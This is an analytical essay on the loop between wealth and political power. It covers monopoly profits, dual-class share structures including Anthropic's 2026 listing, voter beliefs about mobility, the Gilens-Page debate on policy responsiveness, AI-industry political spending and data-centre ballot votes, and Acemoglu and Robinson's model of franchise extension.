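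### The loop between market power and political power

A dominant firm has more spare profit to spend on politics, and more to protect, than a firm in a competitive industry. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales calls the result a "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family, in which firms use money to gain political power and then use that power to protect their money. Concentration also makes firms more willing to spend on lobbying, because they share the benefits with fewer rivals. Suppose that a licensing rule would keep out a new competitor and so preserve 200 million a year in profits. A monopolist gains the whole sum and would pay almost that much for the rule. If ten equal firms share the market, each gains only 20 million and hopes that the other nine will do the lobbying.

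Zingales wants a balance in which the state is strong enough to enforce rules on firms and firms are strong enough to resist confiscation. He does not think weakening firms is always the answer, because a government with nobody to resist it can take what it likes.

The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz has tried to measure the economic half of the loop. He argues in Project Syndicate that competition over technology leaves one or two winners in each industry, who then secure their lead with patents, updates and purchases of smaller rivals. He divides corporate income into wages, a market rate of interest on capital, and the remainder, which he counts as monopoly profit. By this measure, monopoly profit reached 31 per cent of American corporate income in the first Gilded Age (1870–1914), when mergers combined more than 2,000 firms into 157 in a decade. It has reached about 25 per cent since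 1981.

The size of the remainder depends heavily on the cost of capital Kurz assumes. In *Accounting for Factorless Income* (2018), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman examined a similar remainder and thought it was more plausibly explained by errors in the estimated cost of capital than by rising profits. The political half of the loop is even harder to measure. Kurz points to lobbying, campaign donations, social networks controlled by single billionaires, and the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which freed companies to spend independently on elections. Wealth could affect policy through all of these channels, but listing them does not establish how much it does.

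*Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) reports that as the number of billionaires rose over the past decade, the average democracy score fell in the ten countries that have the most of them. Almost any two things that changed steadily during those years would be correlated. The average is also weighted by population, and China and India have about three-quarters of the ten countries' people, so it is a poor guide to the West. Germany and Canada have many billionaires and stable democracies. Naudé suggests that fortunes from digital technology damage democracy more than older industrial ones, which is a reasonable guess, but ten countries are too few to settle it.

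Kurz's own history shows that the loop between wealth and political power can break. He credits antitrust enforcement under Theodore Roosevelt and the New Deal under Franklin Roosevelt with ending the first Gilded Age, and both presidents took office while the monopolies were rich.

### Controlling a company without owning it

Whoever decides how a company spends its money gains political power from it, and that person need not own much of the company. The usual rule is one vote per share, but American corporate law lets a company issue shares with more votes or none. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold 10 with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 with one vote each. The founders then cast 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 per cent, while receiving 10 per cent of the profits. Anyone who holds ten-vote shares amounting to more than one-eleventh of a company can outvote all the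 other owners combined if their shares carry one vote each.

This lets the founders make the company's other owners share the cost of political influence, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson's landowners can only hope that others will pay. If the founders have the company spend 1 million on lobbying, they bear 100,000 of the cost through their shares, and the other owners bear 900,000. When the lobbying helps the whole company, the founders also get only a tenth of the gain. When it protects something that only they enjoy, such as their control or their standing with a government, they get all of the benefit for a tenth of the cost.

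This kind of control weakens as the company grows by selling shares. If it sells another 20 ordinary shares to the public, the founders will hold 100 of the 210 votes, or 47.6 per cent, and can be outvoted.

Such structures are now common in the United States. According to the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41 per cent of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, against about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Investors accept fewer votes partly because the companies have done well. Ritter's figures show that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

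### Anthropic's share structure

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock and calls the structure "novel".

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
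| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes does not depend on how much stock they own. On Lichtenberg's figures, each of the seven has about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of that, which would leave them with 2 per cent. If those remaining shares carried ten votes each and all others carried one, the founders would cast about 17 per cent of the votes. At Anthropic they would still cast 50.1 per cent, even if the company sold more shares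 to the public. Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four founders are enough to direct the vote, since it takes only a majority of the seven. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The arrangement ends once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

Anthropic fills only three of its seven board seats by general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors and can remove them. Anthropic set up the trust as an independent body, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help balance profit against the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and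 one vacant seat. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trust's power has no expiry date, so it could outlast the founders' control.

For now, the trust has limited power over Anthropic. According to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company mainly through the directors they pick, and the trust's share carries no vote on general shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. The trust can stop the founders from filling the whole board, but it has not yet had to oppose them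 in public under the new rules.

Wealth alone does not bring formal control of Anthropic. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of the stock after the November listing and Google 13.4 per cent, and neither can vote on general matters. Google and other suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. These contracts give the suppliers a familiar kind of de facto power, but do not show that anyone has used it. Customers and the public have no say in choosing the founders or the trustees, even though the trust exists partly for the public's benefit.

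The filing for the listing warned that Class A holders would generally be unable to change the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote", and investors still bought about $81 billion of stock in the public offering. They needed to trust that courts would enforce their claim on the profits, but they did not need to believe that they had a say. An institution can depend on public confidence in one of its promises while openly making no promise about control.

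### Why voters might accept the results

Shareholders without votes can sell their shares, but citizens who dislike the distribution of wealth have to live with it or vote to change it. Poorer majorities often don't vote for redistribution, possibly because they expect to be richer later. *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok, 2001) works out when that expectation is a good reason not to.

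In a hypothetical group of ten people, three earn 10,000 a year, four earn 40,000 and three earn 100,000, so the average is 49,000. If the government pooled all incomes and shared them equally, the seven who earn less than the average would gain. But if the poorest three can expect to earn 20,000 in future, the middle four 52,000 and the richest three 74,000, the average is still 49,000 and the middle four expect to be above it. If today's vote fixes the policy for years to come, they will vote with the rich against redistribution, which loses by seven votes to three.

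The example works because an extra unit of income today adds less to expected income tomorrow as people get richer. In a version that Bénabou and Ok fitted to the United States, three-quarters of families are always poorer than average, yet two-thirds expect above-average incomes in the future. These expectations are correct because expected income is an average over good and bad luck, and a few very large successes can pull it above what most people will earn. The effect weakens if people fear bad luck, since redistribution then works as insurance, or if they think the next government will change the policy.

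So the belief that protects the rich need not be an illusion they spread. But people would find it hard to keep that belief if they saw mobility fall.

Voters may also let the rich keep their wealth if they think it was won fairly, even when they have no hope of becoming rich themselves. Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso studied this in *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018), using surveys in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Sweden. They asked people to estimate how many of 100 children from the poorest fifth of families would end up in each fifth as adults. Americans thought that about 12 would reach the top fifth, when the real figure was about 8. Europeans tended to be too pessimistic about their own countries.

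The researchers then showed a random half of the respondents short animations about how rarely poor children become rich and rich children become poor. Because the viewers were chosen at random, any later difference between the two halves must come from the animations. The animations made respondents on both the left and the right more pessimistic about mobility. Average support for redistribution also rose, mainly for policies that equalise opportunity, such as spending on education, but this increase came from respondents on the left. Those on the right did not want the government to do more, possibly because they saw it as part of the problem.

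This casts some doubt on the second premise as it applies to markets. If control through markets worked only while people thought markets were fair, evidence of unfairness should threaten elites. In the experiment, it did so only among people who also trusted the state to correct the unfairness. An elite could therefore be safe even if the public came to think badly of markets, as long as the public thought even less of politicians. But the experiment measured survey answers after a brief video, and years of visible unfairness might have a larger effect. Kurz argues that they already have, and that workers who lost their livelihoods to policies they saw as unjust turned to anti-democratic movements.

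### Is capture a use of markets or a departure from them?

Defenders of free markets, Stigler among them, can accept most of this evidence and reject the conclusion. An airline cartel that the government enforces is the opposite of a free market, and so is a court ruling for sale. On this view, the remedy for capture is more market and less state, because a government with no power to restrict entry, fix prices or hand out subsidies would have nothing to sell, and rich people could spend their money only on what others freely offered them.

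The objection holds for the airlines but is less convincing for patents, company law and property itself, which every market needs and somebody has to write. The monopoly profits that Kurz describes depend largely on patents, and the founders' vote at Anthropic depends on Delaware's corporate law. A state too small to grant such favours would also be too small to support modern markets. Naudé cites many thinkers, including Marx, Schumpeter and Polanyi, whose arguments imply that capitalism inherently tends towards cronyism. The evidence doesn't require so strong a conclusion, and the first premise needs only that markets can produce fortunes large enough to bend the rules, even if bending them makes the market less free.

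A better defence of markets is that they break up the power they create. Goldstein and Salib argue this in *Liberalism Forever* as part of a wider defence of liberal institutions. They say an early lead need not last, because owners trade, rivals find better uses for a resource, and high prices encourage people to invent substitutes. If a firm stays dominant anyway, a democracy can split it up. Their examples are Standard Oil and U.S. Steel, neither of which dominates its market today.

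Standard Oil is a fair test because it was about as powerful as an American company has ever been. John D. Rockefeller founded it in 1870, and within about ten years it controlled about 90 per cent of US oil refining. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst published letters showing that the company had paid Joseph Foraker, a sitting senator from Ohio. Foraker said the money was for legal work.

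Competition did much of what Goldstein and Salib would predict. Prospectors found huge new oilfields in Texas, the companies that became Gulf and Texaco grew up around them, and electric light began to replace the kerosene lamp. By 1911, before any court had broken it up, Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen to roughly two-thirds. Competition also reduced U.S. Steel's share of American steel from about two-thirds to about half by the time the Supreme Court refused to dissolve the company in 1920.

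Antitrust law was slower. Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company out of the Rockefeller trust in 1892. Standard then reorganised in New Jersey, which had recently changed its law to let one company own others. Congress had passed the Sherman Act against monopolies in 1890, but the federal government did not sue Standard until 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911. For nearly two decades, a company could escape one state's voters by moving to another state that wanted its business.

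The break-up also dispersed market power more than wealth. It divided Standard into 34 companies and gave every shareholder a proportional stake in each. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard, now owned about a quarter of each company, and he became richer as their share prices rose. The oil industry also kept much of its political influence. In 1959 it obtained limits on oil imports, the kind of protection that Stigler described, which lasted until 1973.

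Goldstein and Salib are therefore right that the leading firm of one age rarely dominates the next, but wealth does not necessarily lose its political influence when the firm loses its dominance. The antitrust half of their argument also depends on a public that wants action and a government that can still take it. Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, which ran in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904, had made the company notorious by the time Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued. Its readers were angry about the monopoly, but they still believed that a president and the courts could act against it.

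## Whose preferences government policy follows

Individual cases are poor evidence about who usually decides policy. Tarbell's readers wanted the government to act against Standard Oil, and within a few years it did, but air passengers waited forty years for Congress to open the airline market to competition. A better test is to take a long list of proposed policies, find out what people at different incomes thought of each one, and check which became law. If elections let a minority control policy, that minority's preferences should predict which proposals became law, and taking everyone else's into account should improve the prediction only a little.

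### Gilens and Page's result

The best-known test of this kind is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. It draws on 1,779 questions from national opinion polls between 1981 and 2002. Each question asked whether people favoured a policy change, such as cutting Medicare or giving the president a line-item veto. Gilens and his team checked whether the change took place within four years. It did in 588 cases, or about a third.

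Pollsters ask about income in different ways, so Gilens estimated support at fixed points on the income scale. In the 2014 study, people at the 50th percentile represent average citizens and people at the 90th represent "economic elites". Gilens and Page also combined the positions of 43 interest groups, including business lobbies, labour unions and the National Rifle Association.

The study first used each set of preferences alone to predict which changes would happen, then all three together. A coefficient near zero means a group's support barely changes the prediction.

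| Preferences of | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and organised business groups have substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens have little or none. In their analysis, average citizens' preferences appear to influence policy when considered alone, but this influence almost disappears once the preferences of the affluent are taken into account. Many journalists reported that the study had found the United States to be an oligarchy, which Gilens and Page had not said.

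Families at the 90th percentile of income are better described as "affluent" than as "elites." In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), the political scientist Peter Enns puts the income of such a family at just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn between them. The affluent vote and donate more than most people, but hardly any of them could get a senator on the phone.

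### Getting your way without influence

Suppose a parliament considers ten proposals. The affluent and the middle both favour five, both oppose three, and disagree about two. The parliament always follows the affluent and ignores the middle. The affluent get their way on all ten proposals and the middle on eight, so anyone comparing laws with opinion polls would think both groups were doing well. The difference in their influence would appear only if one group changed its mind. The parliament would still pass one of the five popular proposals if the middle turned against it, but not if the affluent did.

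In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed Gilens's data and found that majorities of affluent and middle-income Americans were on the same side for 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or about 90 per cent. On those policies, a government that followed only the affluent would still have done what most middle-income Americans wanted.

Middle-income and affluent people may have the same top priority even when they differ in how much they support each policy. Suppose 70 per cent of the middle and 58 per cent of the affluent want cleaner rivers, while 50 per cent of the middle and 38 per cent of the affluent want a new railway. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, but a politician with time for one bill would choose the rivers whichever group she consulted. Enns made this general point in *Reconsidering the middle*, a reply to Gilens. Gilens has called representation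 by coincidence a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy".

Gilens is right that getting your way because you happen to agree with richer people is different from having power, because it lasts only as long as you agree. But people who usually get what they want have little reason to rebel, which may help to explain why a majority would put up with having no influence. The polls cannot show why middle-income and richer people agree. Gramsci would have suspected that the middle had absorbed the views of the people above it, but the two groups may simply have similar interests in matters like roads, defence and crime. Branham and colleagues think this agreement may be more important than the small difference in how often each group wins when they disagree.

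### Whether the statistics can separate the groups

The affluent and the middle agree so much that it is hard to measure the influence of each. The correlation between the two groups' support for policies is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. To estimate the middle's influence, a study has to compare policies that had equal support among the affluent but different levels of support among the middle, and there are few of those.

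Gilens and Page thought that the polls exaggerated how similar the two groups' preferences were, because an oddly worded question can push both groups' answers in the same direction. They estimated this shared error from 116 sets of near-identical questions and removed it, which lowered the correlation to 0.78. Their coefficients of 0.03 and 0.76 come from the corrected data.

Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data with the same correlations, setting the true influence of middle-income citizens himself to see how often the method would miss it. When he set their coefficient at about 0.4, more than half the figure for the affluent, the method estimated it at practically zero in over 20 per cent of trials. When he set it at 0.56, equal to the coefficient for interest groups, this still happened in more than 10 per cent.

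Gilens reran Bashir's simulation and found a serious problem with it. Bashir had generated about 50,000 datasets and kept only the 5 per cent or so in which each group's preferences, taken alone, predicted policy about as well as in the real data. This excluded most of the cases in which the middle's influence would have been visible. Bashir had also converted the simulated outcomes to yes or no after choosing the true coefficients, which made the coefficients smaller than he intended. Without these two steps, the method put the middle's influence at practically zero in less than 1 per cent of cases. Gilens's argument is stronger, because a high correlation between the groups' preferences makes estimates less precise but does not by itself push one group's estimate towards zero.

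The correction for shared error is a weaker point. Enns finds that the results depend on the amount of error assumed, and he thinks the estimate is almost certainly too high. Since nobody knows the true amount, the 0.03 figure is much less certain than it looks.

Bashir's other observations do not depend on his simulation. All three sets of preferences together account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes. When majorities of both the middle and the affluent opposed a change, it still happened 23 per cent of the time. Changes that at least 80 per cent of the affluent wanted happened only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for changes with the same level of support from the middle. The affluent may have more influence than other people, but they do not dominate the government, since they fail to get about half of the changes they overwhelmingly want.

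### Enns and the preference gap

In earlier work, Gilens tried to avoid the problem of agreement by looking only at policies where support differed by more than ten percentage points between two income groups. For the 723 policies where the affluent and the poor (people at the 10th income percentile) differed this much, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. This seemed to confirm that the preferences of the poor did not affect policy, and researchers in several countries copied the method.

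Enns argues that the method creates a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a set of data disappears when someone combines the parts. These invented figures show how:

| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% |
| The affluent | 40% | 50% |
| The poor | 60% | 35% |
| The poor | 80% | 45% |

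An extra 20 points of support from the poor goes with an extra 10 points in the chance of adoption, both among policies that the affluent like more and among policies that the poor like more. But a straight line fitted to all four rows is exactly flat, as if the poor's opinion made no difference. This is because the policies that the affluent like more have less support from the poor but a better chance of adoption at any given level of that support, and the two effects cancel out.

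Gilens's data show a similar pattern. When Enns controls for which group likes a policy more, the coefficient for the poor rises from 0.02 to 0.33, and the coefficient for the affluent falls from 0.46 to 0.31. He also simulated data in which policy responded equally to both groups and applied Gilens's method to them. The method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's results.

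Enns notes that this does not show that policy responds equally to rich and poor. In another simulation, he made policy follow only the affluent, yet after he removed the paradox, the results still suggested that it followed both groups about equally. Making policy follow only the poor gave nearly the same result. The two groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show which group has influence. Enns's analysis therefore undermines the claim that government ignores most people, but it does not show that government responds to them.

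He also compares the influence of the public as a single group with that of the lobbies. On a common scale, the coefficient is 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, and the difference between the public and business is within the margin of error. So policy follows public opinion to some extent, even after allowing for organised interests. But the public includes the affluent, so officials who listened only to them would produce a similar result.

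Even so, policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to become law. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”* (2026), and said it sounded close to what people had taken from Gilens in the first place. Enns doubts that this gives the affluent an advantage. Only 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare in 1986. If the cut was more likely to pass because the affluent disliked it less, he asks, how did that benefit the 83 per cent of them who did not support it?

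Enns's example is a good one, but it concerns a policy that almost nobody wanted. When most affluent people want a policy, better odds of getting it are clearly useful to them, though it is still an open question whether they cause those odds. The political scientist Robert Erikson has suggested that the wider political environment may be less favourable to what poorer people want. Party leaders, large companies or billionaires might favour the same policies as the affluent for their own reasons, in which case the affluent would get the policies they want without having much influence themselves.

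### Who wins when they disagree

Branham and colleagues look at the 185 policies on which a majority of middle-income people took one side and a majority of affluent people took the other. They count how often each group got the outcome it wanted, rather than using regression.

| Outcome | Only the middle in favour | Only the affluent in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 20 | 40 |
| Not adopted | 58 | 67 |

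The affluent won 98 times (53 per cent), getting 40 changes they wanted and avoiding 58 they did not. Middle-income people won the other 87 (47 per cent). The split is nearly even, and Branham and colleagues conclude that inequality in representation is limited.

Comparing the results with a coin toss understates how well the affluent did, because most proposals fail and the middle more often opposed the change. If officials had ignored both groups and adopted 60 of the 185 policies at random, the number that actually passed, the middle would have won about 98 times on average and the affluent about 87, the reverse of what happened. Similarly, 37 per cent of the policies that only the affluent favoured became law, against 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured. With so few cases, that difference is only just large enough to take seriously.

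The policies that the affluent won against the wishes of the middle class were also more ideologically mixed than the word "oligarchy" implies. Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and 8 as liberal, including access to the abortion pill RU-486. The two groups disagreed on only 35 policies about taxes, the budget and labour, where the rich have most to gain, and the affluent won 20 of them.

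Poor people got the policies they wanted less often. When majorities of the poor and the middle wanted a change and the affluent did not, the change happened 20 per cent of the time, slightly less often than when no group wanted it. When only the affluent wanted a change, it happened 38 per cent of the time, nearly as often as when all three groups did. Some of these combinations include fewer than a hundred policies, but they are the strongest sign in the data that the support of the affluent has more influence on policy than other people's.

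Counting wins also treats every policy as equally important, so a tax reform that moves hundreds of billions of dollars counts the same as a minor change in foreign aid. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement in the data, each recorded as a separate win for the affluent. Counting the agreement once would make the affluent look less successful, but the agreement also mattered far more than most policies on the list.

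### The people and policies missing from the polls

None of these studies measures the influence of an elite in the strict sense, because national polls include too few multimillionaires to measure their opinions. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had found belonged to the truly wealthy, but Enns replies that their data cannot test this. People at the 90th percentile have incomes and jobs much closer to those of the median household than to those of multimillionaires, and he finds that their opinions cannot stand in for those of the very rich. Some donor networks expect members to give more each year than an affluent family earns.

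Gelman finds it hard to imagine that influence does not rise steeply between the richest tenth and the very richest, and Enns agrees. The evidence for this comes from studies of lobbying and state capture, which show how rich people and firms get particular favours. Nobody has a comparable list of what billionaires wanted from government over twenty years and how often they got it.

The polls also cover only policies that someone had already proposed. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that one way to exercise power is to keep an issue from coming up. A tax that no party will propose does not appear in the surveys, so it does not count as a defeat for the people who would have voted for it. This could hide a great deal of elite control. The argument is also easy to abuse, because a lack of evidence would fit it too. To test it, researchers would have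 to find proposals with wide public support and trace who stopped them from reaching a vote.

### Evidence from Europe

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard 2021), a systematic review of 25 studies containing 1,163 estimates, found that the gap between how closely policy follows the preferences of the rich and those of the poor was at least as large outside the United States as inside it. If campaign money explained the American results, the gap should be smaller in northern Europe, where incomes are more equal, unions are stronger, more people vote and private donations matter less.

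Across all countries, policy followed the rich more closely than the poor in about two-thirds of comparisons, and the poor more closely in 12 per cent. In comparisons between the rich and the middle, policy followed the rich more closely in about 60 per cent and the middle more closely in about 10 per cent. The rest were roughly equal or too uncertain to classify.

Findings about whose preferences policy follows depend heavily on how researchers set up the calculation. The most extreme finding is that policy moves with the preferences of the rich and against those of the poor. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate a 59 per cent chance of this result when a model includes several income groups together, as Gilens and Page's does, and an 8 per cent chance when each group has its own model. Such a result should be less common where rich and poor mostly agree, as they do in the countries studied, so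 the method probably explains much of the higher figure. Even with separate models, the rich appear better represented than the poor 68 per cent of the time.

Studies of Germany and the Netherlands closely match Gilens's findings, but they confirm them less strongly than they seem to because they also use his methods. If comparing only policies on which rich and poor people's preferences differ can make poor people's influence disappear in American data, it can do the same in German data.

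The similarity between countries might have a cause other than money. Richer people tend to follow politics more closely, so they may be quicker to support a change that the government is about to make anyway. Elkjær found signs of this in Denmark. He and Torben Iversen also studied social spending in 21 democracies. Short-term changes seemed to follow the preferences of the rich, but the long-run level followed those of the middle class. This weakens the case for elite control, since the level determines how much people receive.

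Comparing policies directly with what each group wanted produces smaller gaps. The largest such study, *Rich have a slight edge*, covers about 3,000 proposals in thirty countries over almost forty years, and its title fairly describes what most of these studies find. A slight edge on every issue can add up over decades, but it is far from control, at least by the richest tenth.

### AI money and data centres in 2026

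A much narrower elite put money into influencing AI policy through the 2026 American elections. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political committee called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It favoured light national rules for AI over stricter state laws. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

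AI companies and their investors were therefore funding both sides of the argument. When rich factions oppose each other, one can win without the rich as a group having defeated anyone. Voters may even gain some choice, though only between positions that somebody was willing to fund.

A political committee's record of wins is poor evidence of its power. If it backs 30 candidates and the only winners are the 27 who were comfortably ahead before it spent anything, its 90 per cent success rate shows only that it picked likely winners. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing close races that were similar except for the spending, then checking how the winners voted on AI. Even that would miss legislators who quietly dropped a bill because they did not want to be the next target. The threat can influence them without the committee spending anything, and this influence does not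 show up in election results.

Defeats are easier to interpret, because they show that money was not enough. Gelman's example is New York City's 2025 mayoral election, which Andrew Cuomo lost despite the support of rich donors. Local votes on data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, are another example. Political Wire (2026), in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, reports that on 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

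These votes lacked most of the conditions that help small groups win. Stigler's air travellers each lost a little and had no separate vote on airline licensing. People living beside a proposed data centre expect to lose a lot and know who is responsible, and they could vote on that one subject directly, without relying on a legislator. The results are good evidence that a rich industry cannot simply buy a majority on a question that people care about and can decide for themselves.

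These ballot results are much weaker evidence about who controls AI policy. Measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so those places are not a representative sample of the country. The results also don't determine how companies train or sell AI. A company that loses in one town can look for land in another, much as Standard Oil moved to New Jersey. State legislatures could also take the decision away from towns. If they did so after results like these, that would be better evidence of capture than the size of any committee's budget.

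## Democracy as a concession elites cannot easily take back

A state legislature can take a planning decision away from a town by passing a law, but taking the vote away from most of a population is much harder. Some political economists think this difficulty explains why elites let the majority vote. On their account, elites conceded democracy because they stood to lose more by keeping power, and the majority accepted the vote because elites could not easily take it back.

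Extending the vote cost the rich a lot of money. British taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to about 19 per cent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites accepted these costs because they feared revolution and because nobody would have believed a less costly promise.

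### Why the poor turn down a promise

Their model has a rich elite, which governs, and a poor majority. Most of the time the poor are too disorganised to revolt. Now and then, perhaps in a war or a slump, they get an opportunity. A revolt then always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy and leaves the elite with nothing. Each period runs in this order:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor can revolt.
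2. The elite either extends the vote or keeps power and decides how much to transfer to the poor.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set taxes and transfers themselves.

The elite would like to pay the poor only while the danger lasts. The poor expect this, so a promise of future transfers is worth little to them. The elite lacks a credible commitment, a promise that it would find hard to break.

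Suppose transfers are worth 10 a period to the poor, who value next period's income at 0.9 times the same income today. They have a 0.2 chance of being able to revolt in any given later period, and a revolt today is worth 60 to them.

Transfers only under threat: 10 + 0.2 × 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 + 18 = 28

Transfers in every period: 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100

The elite would much prefer to pay 28, but the poor would revolt rather than accept it. They would accept 100, and the vote is worth that much to them because it lets them go on choosing the transfers after the danger to the elite has passed.

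The elite cannot hand over 60 at once, because the model caps taxes. Above a certain rate, people move their wealth into activities the state cannot tax, and revenue collapses. In the example, the elite can pay at most 10 a period.

Elites have less need to extend the vote when the threat of revolt is more frequent. If the chance of another opportunity to revolt were 0.7, transfers under threat would be worth 10 + 63 = 73, and the poor would accept them. In this example, they would accept transfers whenever that chance was above about 0.56. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state well before it got democracy. Germany fits the explanation imperfectly, since all German men over 25 could vote after 1870, although their parliament could not appoint ministers.

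The reasoning also has a gap when threats are rare. Suppose the poor are certain that the elite will extend the vote at the next threat. Taking 10 now and the vote later is then worth about 74 to them, so they would accept transfers today and the elite could wait. But if the elite always waits, the poor stop expecting the vote and revolt, so neither always conceding nor always stalling is stable. In the example, waiting and revolting are worth the same to the poor if they expect the elite to concede at about 44 per cent of threats. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) have published a correction to *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* The main point survives, because transfers under threat still cannot keep the peace by themselves when threats are rare. But a threatened elite may risk delaying the vote, and some of those delays will end in revolution.

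Elites can also make a lasting transfer of wealth without giving anyone the vote. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, both under pressure from the communist advance in China. Land reform lasts because a family that owns its field does not need the government to renew the transfer every year. Both countries became relatively equal but did not become democracies until much later.

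### How hard the vote is to revoke

Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the elite can never take the vote back. They argue that people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties. Goldstein and Salib add that revoking the vote takes either a coup or the broad consent needed to change a constitution.

Neither obstacle reliably prevented reversals in Europe. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) lists the reforms and reversals in 22 European countries between 1820 and 1938. By my count, 13 of the 22 cut back voting rights at least once, in law or in practice. Britain, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands were among those that never did.

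The vote is worth less to the poor if the elite might revoke it. Suppose the elite has a 5 per cent chance of revoking it in each period and pays the poor nothing afterwards. The vote is then worth 69 to the poor, which is still more than a revolt is worth. If the chance is 10 per cent, the vote is worth only 53, and they revolt. A vote that people do not expect to last is only another promise of transfers. The elite therefore gains from making the vote hard to revoke, even though it may regret this once the danger of revolt is over.

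### Revolutions abroad and reform at home

Nobody can directly measure how much a government in 1848 feared revolution, so Aidt and Jensen looked at revolutions in other countries. A rising in Paris may persuade both workers in Copenhagen and their king that a rising in Copenhagen would succeed, even though it gives the workers no more weapons. The king of Denmark promised a wider vote in March 1848, as revolution spread across central Europe.

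Aidt and Jensen counted 42 events in which armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of a state for at least a month. They left out coups and civil wars, and based their main results on the 16 largest events. They then ran two tests:

- The first followed the share of adults with the vote in 12 Western European countries, counting only men until women could vote. It allowed for permanent differences between countries, for shocks common to all of them in each two-year period, and for income, population, schooling and war. One more revolution elsewhere in Europe went with an increase of nearly two percentage points in the share of people who could vote.
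- The second looked at when countries passed major reforms. One more revolution elsewhere raised the odds of a reform that year by 75 per cent. For a country with a 4 per cent chance of reform, that means a rise to nearly 7 per cent.

They also report a long-run effect of around 30 percentage points. An estimate of this kind applies to a threat that stays higher year after year, so it overstates the effect a single revolution could have.

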